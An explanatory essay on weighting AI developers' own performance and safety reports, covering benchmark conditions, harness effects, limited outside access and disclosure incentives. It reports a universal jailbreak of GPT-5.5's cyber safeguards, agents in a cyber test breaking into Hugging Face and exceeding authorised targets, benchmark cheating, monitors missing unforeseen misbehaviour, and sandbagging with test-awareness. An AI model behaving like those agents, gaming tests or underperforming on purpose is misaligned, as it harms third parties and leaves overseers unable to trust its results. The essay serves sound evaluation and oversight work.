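# How evaluators should weight AI developers' own reports of performance and behaviour when verification is limited

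## What developers report about their models, and why outsiders can check only part of it

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 around its release in April 2026. In six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not check the final version because of what The Decoder described as a configuration issue. Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public had only OpenAI's word about that version.

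OpenAI reported that its campaigns with outside red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. That may well be true, but OpenAI could also have reported it in good faith and been wrong, because a red team's failure to break a system shows only that that particular team found no way through in the time it had.

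Much of what the public knows about advanced AI models comes from the companies that develop them. Any statement by a developer about its own model is a self-report, whether it gives a score, a safety finding, an account of an incident or a detail about training. An evaluator is anyone outside the developer who must judge the model, such as a testing organisation, a regulator, the publisher of a benchmark or a company deciding whether to buy. The evaluator must decide how much weight to give each self-report, meaning how far it should change the evaluator's belief, given how likely the developer would be to make it if it were false.

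Many self-reports appear in system cards and risk reports. A developer publishes a system card with a model to describe its tests, behaviour and safeguards. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, has a section on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

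Outsiders usually have black-box access, which means they can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs, as any paying customer can. Deep access means anything beyond that, such as the model's reasoning text, its internals, training records, internal documents or conversations with staff. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which also proposes a formal scale of access levels, sometimes counts reasoning text as part of black-box access. Black-box access is much more useful for checking some kinds of self-report than others.

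### Four kinds of self-report

Test scores are the easiest to check. Most come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and retries, and the same model can score differently in a different harness. The scoring rule matters as much. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, and the result ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR counted cheating, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

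OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows how far an outsider can get. OpenAI gives the model 56.5 on HealthBench, a benchmark of performance and safety in health conversations, after a deduction for long answers. The raw score was 58.4, the average answer ran to 2,313 characters, and the penalty is 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Anyone can redo the sum:

58.4 − 2.99 × (2,313 − 2,000) / 500 ≈ 56.5

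The deduction is reasonable, because long answers can score higher without being more useful. It also reduces the older GPT-5's lead over GPT-5.5 from 4.7 points to 1.2. An outsider with the benchmark and the released model can rerun the test.

Outsiders cannot check some other scores in the same card. OpenAI built its "Production Benchmarks" for disallowed content from examples representative of difficult conversations in its production data, so nobody outside the company has the prompts. On the hate category, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868, against 0.943 for its predecessor GPT-5.4. OpenAI attributes the low score to requests to translate offensive text, which do not break its policies. This explanation is plausible, but an outsider would need the prompts to confirm it. Black-box access also gives no direct way to learn whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions.

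Findings about behaviour include how often a model deceives, refuses or cheats. Black-box testing can refute claims about behaviour more easily than it can prove them. One working jailbreak disproves the claim that safeguards block all jailbreaks, but even a thousand failed attempts don't prove it. Outsiders can measure refusals on prompts they choose, but developers' figures often concern real use, and outsiders lack the data to check those.

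To test GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recordings of coding agents working inside the company, cut them off at a chosen point, and had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 each continue from there, with a simulator replacing the outside tools. An automated monitor then graded each continuation for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 in several categories, nearly all of it at low severity. For both models, 0.01% of continuations received grade 3 and none received grade 4.

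Those rates depend on how accurate the monitor is. OpenAI reports that the monitor caught 97.6% of cases in a set of 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as grade 3, and 69% in a set of 63 borderline ones. When OpenAI removed the description of a type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a type nobody had foreseen, the monitor gave grade 3 to less than half of the traffic that should have received it. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these results. Checking any of them would require the recordings, the simulator and the monitor, all of which OpenAI holds internally.

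Developers often hide a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, from users, which further limits what outsiders can check. In OpenAI's own tests, monitors that could read this text were substantially more informative than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, so black-box testers lack some of the best evidence. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare most black-box testing to asking a machine whether it is safe. They want evaluators to inspect model internals because behaviour varies with where the model is deployed. They concede that developers themselves have limited insight into those internals, so deeper access would help less than the comparison suggests.

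Black-box access is almost no use for checking a developer's account of an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, work on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings and the limits of their access. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that nobody outside OpenAI, including the three investigators, could query. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public, but OpenAI had switched off its filters for cyber misuse for the test. An outsider with an ordinary account therefore could not recreate the conditions. Hugging Face's own logs might confirm what the agents did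 to its servers, but they would provide little evidence of why.

Even the investigators had to rely on OpenAI for some information. OpenAI defined the period under study and attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. Their deep access did allow them to check how complete the transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board that the agents had used, looked for the action behind each one in their roughly 1,300 transcripts, and concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation also requires running the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. The investigators interviewed nine researchers, but their remit did not cover how the behaviour had arisen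 in training.

Claims about training or internal use are the hardest for outsiders to check, and some are too vague to test. For example, OpenAI states that it trained GPT-5.5 on information publicly available on the internet, information from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provided or generated. It is hard to think of a discovery that would contradict this statement, so it tells an evaluator very little.

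In November 2026 METR published a review, based on about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, of how fast the company's models were improving. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The blogger Zvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump with no other change of pace, but the unreleased models rule that out. METR had also seen both the public and the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which outsiders could not have learned by querying Anthropic's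 public models.

Information from inside a developer can still be unreliable. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

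### Why developers restrict access

Security is the strongest reason to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator who can retrain a model or study its safety filters learns things that would help an attacker if they leaked, and Tlaie and Farrell warn that remote testing exposes models to theft, including by states. Limiting access therefore protects the public as well as the developer. But these risks support controlled access rather than refusal. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let evaluators run some deeper tests without holding the model's parameters, and on-site document rooms like those in other industries.

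Danger is also a good reason to withhold some details, since nobody should publish a working jailbreak or instructions for a weapon. But it seldom justifies withholding the summary result. AISI, for example, reported that it had found a jailbreak and that this took six hours, without revealing the method.

Developers have real trade secrets to protect when they limit outside access. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words can reveal details of its size and architecture, and that an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. But limiting access for this reason mainly benefits the developer, who also decides what counts as a secret and can just as easily use the label to hide embarrassing facts.

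Developers are the only source on their unreleased models, which may include some of their most capable systems. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic says an unreleased system it calls Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it can substitute for the company's researchers, against 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several plausible reasons for keeping such a model in-house: it may suit only internal tasks, it may be too dangerous to release, or its release may speed up competitors.

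Cost and time are the weakest of the usual reasons for limiting outside checks, at least for large developers. Supervising outsiders takes staff away from other work, but the developer sets the release date and so largely decides how long outsiders have to test. Charnock and colleagues found that testing windows ranged from no access before release to more than 20 business days. AISI and the testing organisation Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

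Anthropic's redactions to METR's November review removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". An evaluator can accept both points and still note that avoiding this risk also protects Anthropic's lead. It helps to ask who was denied the information. METR had seen nearly all of what was withheld from the public, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement of it rather than Anthropic's. In a small number of cases, Anthropic judged information too sensitive to show even METR, so nobody outside the company has checked it.

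### Producing facts and analysing them

METR's work at Anthropic and AISI's jailbreak test are both outside evaluation, but they are different kinds of work. Buck, a Redwood Research member writing on the forum LessWrong, separates "fact generation" from "evidence analysis". AISI generated a fact by attacking the safeguards and showing that they failed. Evidence analysis means taking existing facts, often from the developer, and judging what they support. Buck thinks the two require quite different skills and doubts that the same organisation should always do both.

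METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) is an analysis of the February 2026 risk report that assesses, among other things, whether the report supplies adequate information for its claims. It also notes that the report relies substantially on non-public evidence from internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff use the models. An analyst can show that a conclusion does not follow even if every fact is right, but needs an independent source, such as raw data or a fresh test, to show that a fact is wrong. An outside review that endorses a developer's reasoning may therefore leave the developer's numbers as uncertain as before.

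The two jobs also overlap. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators produced their own counts (about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files), but from data that OpenAI had extracted. There was too much data to read by hand, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, read most of it. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the model misled them.

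Buck suspects that outsiders will generate only a fairly small subset of the facts that matter for judging risk, and that the rest will come from the companies. The cases so far support this. The models that matter most for internal risk run only inside the companies, which also hold the logs of what the models did. Producing facts on a large scale is also expensive. Six days of work on the Hugging Face data used roughly $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI supplied. Companies also grant access voluntarily. According to a reader's comment on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledges in a footnote that companies could leave the exercise silently at any time.

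The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both backed having independent evaluators inside their companies, in OpenAI's case with access like an employee's. These evaluators could run more tests of their own, but for past training runs and incidents they would still depend on whatever records the developer had chosen to keep.

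## Stating exactly what a report claims

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" (*GPT-6 Astra*). ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. Nobody can judge the quoted sentence on its own, because it leaves out what the percentage measures and what software surrounded the model. On the same day, the benchmark's makers published a score of 62.7% for the same model on the same games, and both figures are accurate.

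Before deciding how far to believe a headline such as "saturates", which almost no retest could disprove, an evaluator should rewrite it to name one measurement and its conditions, so that it is clear what result would show it to be false. The new version might be "Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games, at high reasoning effort, in a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features". A careful repeat that came out at 80% would cast serious doubt on that claim.

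The right test conditions depend on the type of claim. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes claims about capability, comparisons between models and claims about safeguards. For capability claims, it recommends the strongest harness that a capable user would reasonably use. For comparisons, it recommends fixed tasks, scoring and budget, with either one shared harness or a standard set chosen in advance. For safeguard claims, it recommends testing against the strongest credible attack.

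Developers could do some of this rewriting themselves. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and what would falsify their conclusions. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could meet it with a poor test.

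### The conditions to write down

| Condition | What its omission allows |
|---|---|
| Model version, reasoning setting and active safeguards | Readers take a score from an internal or unfiltered version for a score of the product |
| Harness | Better software around the model looks like a better model |
| Tools | A model with code execution or web search looks like one working unaided |
| Number of attempts | One success in several tries looks like reliable success |
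| Rule for combining attempts | An average, a majority vote and a best result all appear as the same kind of percentage |
| Grader | Cheating counts as success, or correct answers count as failures |
| Subset of questions | Awkward questions drop out, or public questions stand in for private ones |
| Compute spent | A very expensive result looks like ordinary use, or a small budget looks like a limit of the model |
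| Date | Scores, questions and scoring rules change while the benchmark keeps its name |

OpenAI's announcement shows how much a success rate can depend on the number of attempts allowed. On SRE-Bench, which asks a model to work out what a program does without its source code, Astra succeeded on 88.0% of tasks with one attempt each and 99.2% with up to four. The rates for the older GPT-5.6 Sol were 55.9% and 68.7%. Comparing Astra's four-attempt rate with Sol's single-attempt rate would give a gap of 43 percentage points, but the gap is 32 points when both models get one attempt. The four-attempt rate is useful for someone who can tell when an attempt has worked, as an attacker often can, while a user who has to trust the first answer needs the single-attempt rate.

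Developers also change their rules for combining attempts from one release to the next. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, by a writer who also wrote OpenAI's critique of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, gives examples. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI took the majority answer from 64 tries for its model o1 and from 8 for o3. By GPT-5 it had apparently dropped voting and added tools. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic averaged 5 trials for one model, 25 for a later one and then 5 again. The AIME changes matter more, because a majority vote usually raises the score by outvoting occasional wrong answers, whereas averaging more trials only makes the score steadier. The writer attributes some of the inconsistency to the chaos before a launch, which seems likely.

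SWE-bench Verified has 500 coding problems, but OpenAI reported results on 477 of them and Anthropic once used 489. Suppose a model solves 70% of the 477. Its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8%, if it failed all 23 missing problems, to 71.4%, if it solved them all. That 4.6-point range can be enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores.

The same benchmark accepts a solution if it passes a set of automated tests. Project maintainers reviewed accepted solutions for METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) and would have rejected many of them. The tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes tests in the original SWE-bench so specific that they could reject correct fixes. A pass rate therefore measures only how often solutions pass the tests, and an evaluator who wants to know whether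 the code is usable needs a different grader. METR's task-length estimate for GPT-5.4, like its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, depended on how cheating was treated. It fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers threw out successes that came from exploiting shortcuts.

Evaluators need to check which version of a competitor's model produced each score. In two rows of OpenAI's table, the scores listed under Anthropic's Claude Fable come from Mythos, which OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards. OpenAI discloses this in a footnote, but a reader who copies only the table will miss it.

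Dates matter because developers revise their announcements. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the Astra page. Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test was 4.2% in the first copy, 2% about three hours later, and 4.2% again the next day. OpenAI told her that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points. If so, the noise is about as large as the rate. Two Stanford researchers also told Forlini that the system card does not give the number of test items. The safest practice is to save a copy of the page and cite the score with the time of the copy.

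### How far settings move a score

Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, has measured several of these effects. The simplest case in its *Why benchmarking is hard* is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Epoch ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on it with different prompts and randomness settings, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

That range is easy to over-read, since Epoch found the differences statistically insignificant. For a model that gets about 77% of 198 questions right, the standard error is roughly

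√(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) ≈ 0.03

or 3 percentage points, so two runs can differ by 6 points through chance alone. Epoch saw similar variation when it changed nothing. The practical lesson is to ignore small gaps between models on this benchmark. Epoch also found that developers' own GPQA Diamond scores match independent runs, which is a point in the developers' favour on tests this simple.

The harness matters much more when a model has to act over many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model, by up to 15. A weak harness can make a model fail at tasks it could otherwise do. The interface used to send requests to the model can also matter. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer service simulation, between its own interface and a widely used standard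 one.

Epoch found the largest variation between hosting providers, the companies that run open-weight models for customers. According to The Decoder, the model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond at the best hosts and below 40% at the worst. Some hosts cut answers short or refused requests when busy. One never received the setting for reasoning effort, so its "low", "medium" and "high" results were the same.

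Part of that gap comes from unreliable service rather than worse answers. Epoch counted a request that still failed after up to three retries as a wrong answer, which it does not do for the scores on its public benchmarking page. Such failures matter to the host's customers but are irrelevant to whether the developer exaggerated. An outsider who re-runs a test and gets a lower score should therefore rule out the host and the harness as causes before blaming the developer.

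### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that makes ARC-AGI-3, ran Astra itself. Its account, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a score and a cost for every level of reasoning effort. With costs rounded to the nearest $100, the results were:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
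|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The percentages reflect how many actions the model needed compared with a typical human, not the share of puzzles it solved. For each level of a game that the model completes, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical human needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives the example of a human who needs 10 actions and a model that needs 100. The model scores (10/100)², or 1%, although it finished the level. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. The maximum for a level is 115%, and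 later levels count for more.

ARC Prize has also changed this rule. It used to compare models with the second-best human on each level and now uses the median human, and it raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Scores from before the change are not directly comparable with Astra's.

The games in the table come from a "semi-private" set. It holds 55 games, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that explore unknown environments. Another 25 games are public. ARC Prize does not publish the semi-private games, but it has to send them to a developer's servers to test a model, so some leakage is possible.

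The harnesses differ in what information the model retains. In the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's system keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions (which OpenAI calls compaction) instead of cutting them off.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) shows how much a score can depend on test settings. In tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out the game afresh at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

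ARC Prize says the harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare when they all get the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. The 99.9% score is therefore more relevant to a company that plans to use Astra with those features turned on, while someone asking how much better Astra is than earlier models needs the 62.7% score.

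OpenAI's table blurs this distinction by listing Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote discloses that Astra ran in OpenAI's harness. Sol's score came from the standard one. Three months earlier, OpenAI had advised evaluators to label comparisons between differently optimised setups. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had printed 99.9% against 7.8% without the caveat, and gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

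But The Next Web's headline goes too far. The same two settings raised Sol's score to only 38.3%, though that was on the public games, so a score near 100% reflects the model as well as the harness.

A shared harness doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one dispute in July was over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features available for Claude. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, provided the tester reports the settings and the cost. He rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. A high score from such a harness mostly measures the work of the people who built it. An earlier test with Duke University supports Chollet's position. A hand-crafted harness gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 97.1% on a game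 the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

Two smaller details belong in the restated claim. The first is that 99.9% is the best of six results, as OpenAI's note that scores are "the maximum at any effort" implies. The other five lie between 96.7% and 98.6%. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the result at maximum effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the best result. The second detail is that ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run without averaging, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% could easily be chance.

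The same policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, yet every run in the table cost more. A tester's general policy may not describe what happened in a particular case, so evaluators should take the test conditions from the result wherever they can.

### Claims that a model can and claims that it cannot

One demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something, if the evaluator checks that the model did not cheat, recall the answer from training or get hidden help. Astra's lower score in the Standard harness does not undermine the finding that it can play these games at a human level of efficiency with better memory. How reliably it does so is a separate claim, which needs repeated runs.

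The claim that a model cannot do something, like the claim that no jailbreak works, depends on how hard someone tried to make it do so. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it). A failed test is evidence about performance and may not reflect a lack of competence.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, for example, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize studied the models' reasoning and found, among other faults, that they noticed what an action did without working out the general rule. OpenAI's July experiment later showed that the harness had caused part of Sol's trouble. This makes GPT-5.5's near-zero score much weaker evidence that it can't learn a new game, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 would have done well with a better memory.

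Budget creates the same problem. When AISI raised the limit in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest limit. A score is a lower bound if performance is still rising with budget, and OpenAI's playbook recommends that reports label it as one. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats the results of developers' capability tests in general as lower bounds, because an outsider with a better harness or more compute may get more out of the model than its developer did.

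A model might also underperform on purpose (sandbagging). *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that a sufficiently perceptive model can behave exactly like one that lacks an ability, so a safety argument based on behaviour alone has to assume that the model is cooperating. This argument concerns what is possible, and evidence about actual models is more mixed. When Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might get its deployment blocked or its abilities removed, the model still answered correctly. However, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of those samples, which makes the good behaviour less reassuring.

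A report that a model does not do something, as opposed to cannot, should include the number of trials. OpenAI reports that Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, and that Astra did so in 0%. The announcement does not give the number of cases. If a model misbehaves with probability p, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n. A clean record is therefore compatible with a true rate of 3% after 100 trials, and 0.3% after 1,000. These limits apply only to situations like those in the test.

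Outsiders also make careless claims about what AI cannot do. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined academic papers that test language models and estimated that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Only 18.4% of the full papers gave the date of the test, and 21.2% of those on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on. A regulator can therefore read that AI cannot do a task when the paper tested only a cheap model with its reasoning switched off.

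The claim "We found no evidence that the model can do X" deserves very little weight unless the report states who tried to get the model to do X, what harness and budget they used, how many times they tried, and whether results were still improving when they stopped. It deserves considerable weight if a skilled team spent more than any plausible attacker would and its results had levelled off.

### A template for the restated claim

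The template below has one column for each of Astra's scores. An evaluator should write "not stated" wherever a developer has left out a condition, because readers will soon mistake a guess for a fact.

| Field | The 99.9% score | The 62.7% score |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Astra can match typical human efficiency on these games with OpenAI's memory features | Astra does far better than Sol (7.8%) with the same minimal interface |
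| Model and setting | GPT-6 Astra, high effort | GPT-6 Astra, max effort |
| Harness | Provider Adapter | Standard |
| Tools | None beyond the game's controls, by ARC Prize's default | Same |
| Attempts | One run per effort level, by general policy | Same |
| Combination | Best of six effort levels, no averaging | Same |
| Grader | Squared action efficiency against the median human | Same |
| Subset | Semi-private games | Same |
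| Compute | $18,817 at retail prices | $26,098 at retail prices |
| Date | Published 3 September 2026; date of run not stated | Same |
| Would be false if | A repeat under these conditions fell below about 95% | A repeat put Astra level with Sol |
| Does not support | A comparison with Sol's 7.8% | An upper limit on what Astra can do |

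## Judging incentives: what interest, selection and silence do to a report

Once a claim names one measurement, the evaluator can work out whether the developer would prefer a high or low score. A high score on a coding or puzzle benchmark attracts customers, while a high score on a test of how much a model helps with weapons may lead to extra safeguards, a delayed release or questions from a regulator. The same developer can therefore overstate results in one table of a system card and understate them in the next.

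This can happen even if every number in both tables is an honest record of a test. Staff who want a higher score keep improving the harness until the score stops rising, while staff who would welcome a low score have less reason to keep improving it. People also look harder for bugs in results they dislike.

| Subject of the report | What the developer usually prefers | What can pull the other way |
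|---|---|---|
| Ability that customers pay for | A high score | Customers may notice if the product falls short |
| Dangerous ability | A low score | A high score also shows how capable the model is |
| Misbehaviour | A low rate | A high rate for an old model flatters its replacement |
| Incident | A small one, with a cause already fixed | Candour may soften regulators |
| Speed-up of the developer's own research | Unclear | Investors may like a large figure that alarms the public |

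A statement against interest is a report that harms the party making it, and which that party is therefore less likely to make if it is false. The standard rule for updating a belief shows why such a report deserves more weight:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if true) / (chance of the report if false)

Suppose an evaluator gives each of two claims a 50% chance of being true. The developer would announce "our safeguards hold" 90% of the time if that were true and 45% of the time if it were false, perhaps because its testers had missed something. The announcement is twice as likely if the claim is true, so the evaluator's belief should rise from 50% to 67%. The same developer would announce "our safeguards fail against this attack" only 40% of the time if that were true, because it is embarrassing, but perhaps 1% of the time if it were false. This announcement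 is 40 times as likely if the claim is true, so belief should rise to 98%. The percentages are invented, but they would have to change a great deal for the favourable announcement to be the stronger evidence.

If the developer makes no such admission, belief that the safeguards fail drops only from 50% to 38%, because silence was more likely than an admission whether or not they fail.

A developer's admission is better evidence of the direction of an effect than of its size. Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report that its research was speeding up, but METR concluded that the report understated how much. It is therefore safest to treat a damaging report as a lower bound on the problem.

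Some admissions also harm the developer less than they seem to. A developer that announces that its model can break into well-defended networks will worry regulators but also impress investors and companies that buy security tools. Before counting this as a statement against interest, an evaluator should ask what the developer lost by it. A delayed release or a cancelled sale is good evidence of a real loss. OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol often went beyond its authorised target looks damaging alone, but OpenAI published it alongside a clean record for the new model it was launching. OpenAI had much less to gain from reporting that its monitor missed most of the serious misbehaviour of a type not mentioned in the monitor's instructions.

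### When silence is bad news

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied what a reader should conclude when an interested party says nothing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may be vague but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty.

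The same reasoning applies to test scores. Suppose everyone knows that each developer has run a certain test, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that anyone can check a published score. If all the developers stay silent, readers assume an average of 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. The silent ones now average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

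Grossman deliberately chose a hard case, in which the seller has no competitors and will never deal with the buyer again. Buyers' suspicion alone makes this seller disclose, without pressure from rivals or concern for reputation.

If a developer doesn't report its score on a coding benchmark, readers should suspect that the score is low. For a test of a dangerous ability, such as a bioweapons test, they should suspect a high score, because the developer prefers a low one.

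Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result with a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. He states that the result assumes the buyer can verify both each fact and the statement "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders can rarely verify that an AI developer has reported everything it knows. Full disclosure must also have few drawbacks, so silence about the details of a jailbreak is much less suspicious than silence about whether testers found one.

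Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one. This rule is useful for reading a launch announcement. If a developer ran 40 comparable tests and published the best 10, the other 30 results are probably no better than the weakest of those 10.

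Real readers are less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a simple game in which senders could disclose private information to receivers or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and they withheld more when they expected to gain more from it. Their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about missing information unless they got repeated feedback. An evaluator who judges a developer once or twice a year, and seldom learns the truth afterwards, gets very little such feedback.

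### When the developer may not have run the test

Unravelling also fails when silence has an innocent explanation. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not hurt the business. One of his answers is that shareholders can't tell whether the manager has the information, so a manager who stays silent about bad news looks the same as one with no news.

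A small example shows how far this goes. Suppose that 100 developers could each have run a test, that 75 of them did, and that scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 100. The developers publish only scores above 33.3. Of the 75 that ran the test, 25 scored below that line, with an average of 16.7, and say nothing. The 25 that never ran it also say nothing, and their models would have averaged 50. Readers see 50 silent developers and cannot tell the two groups apart, so their best estimate for any one of them is

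(25 × 50 + 25 × 16.7) / 50 ≈ 33.3

A developer with a score of 30 does better by staying silent, and one with a score of 40 does better by publishing. No developer has a reason to switch, so the unravelling stops at a third of the scale.

If p is the chance that a developer ran the test, the general formula for the lowest score worth publishing is

100 × √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

and the share of silent developers that are hiding a result is 1 − √(1 − p).

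| Chance that the developer ran the test | Lowest score it publishes | Share of silences that hide a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 75% | 33 | 50% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

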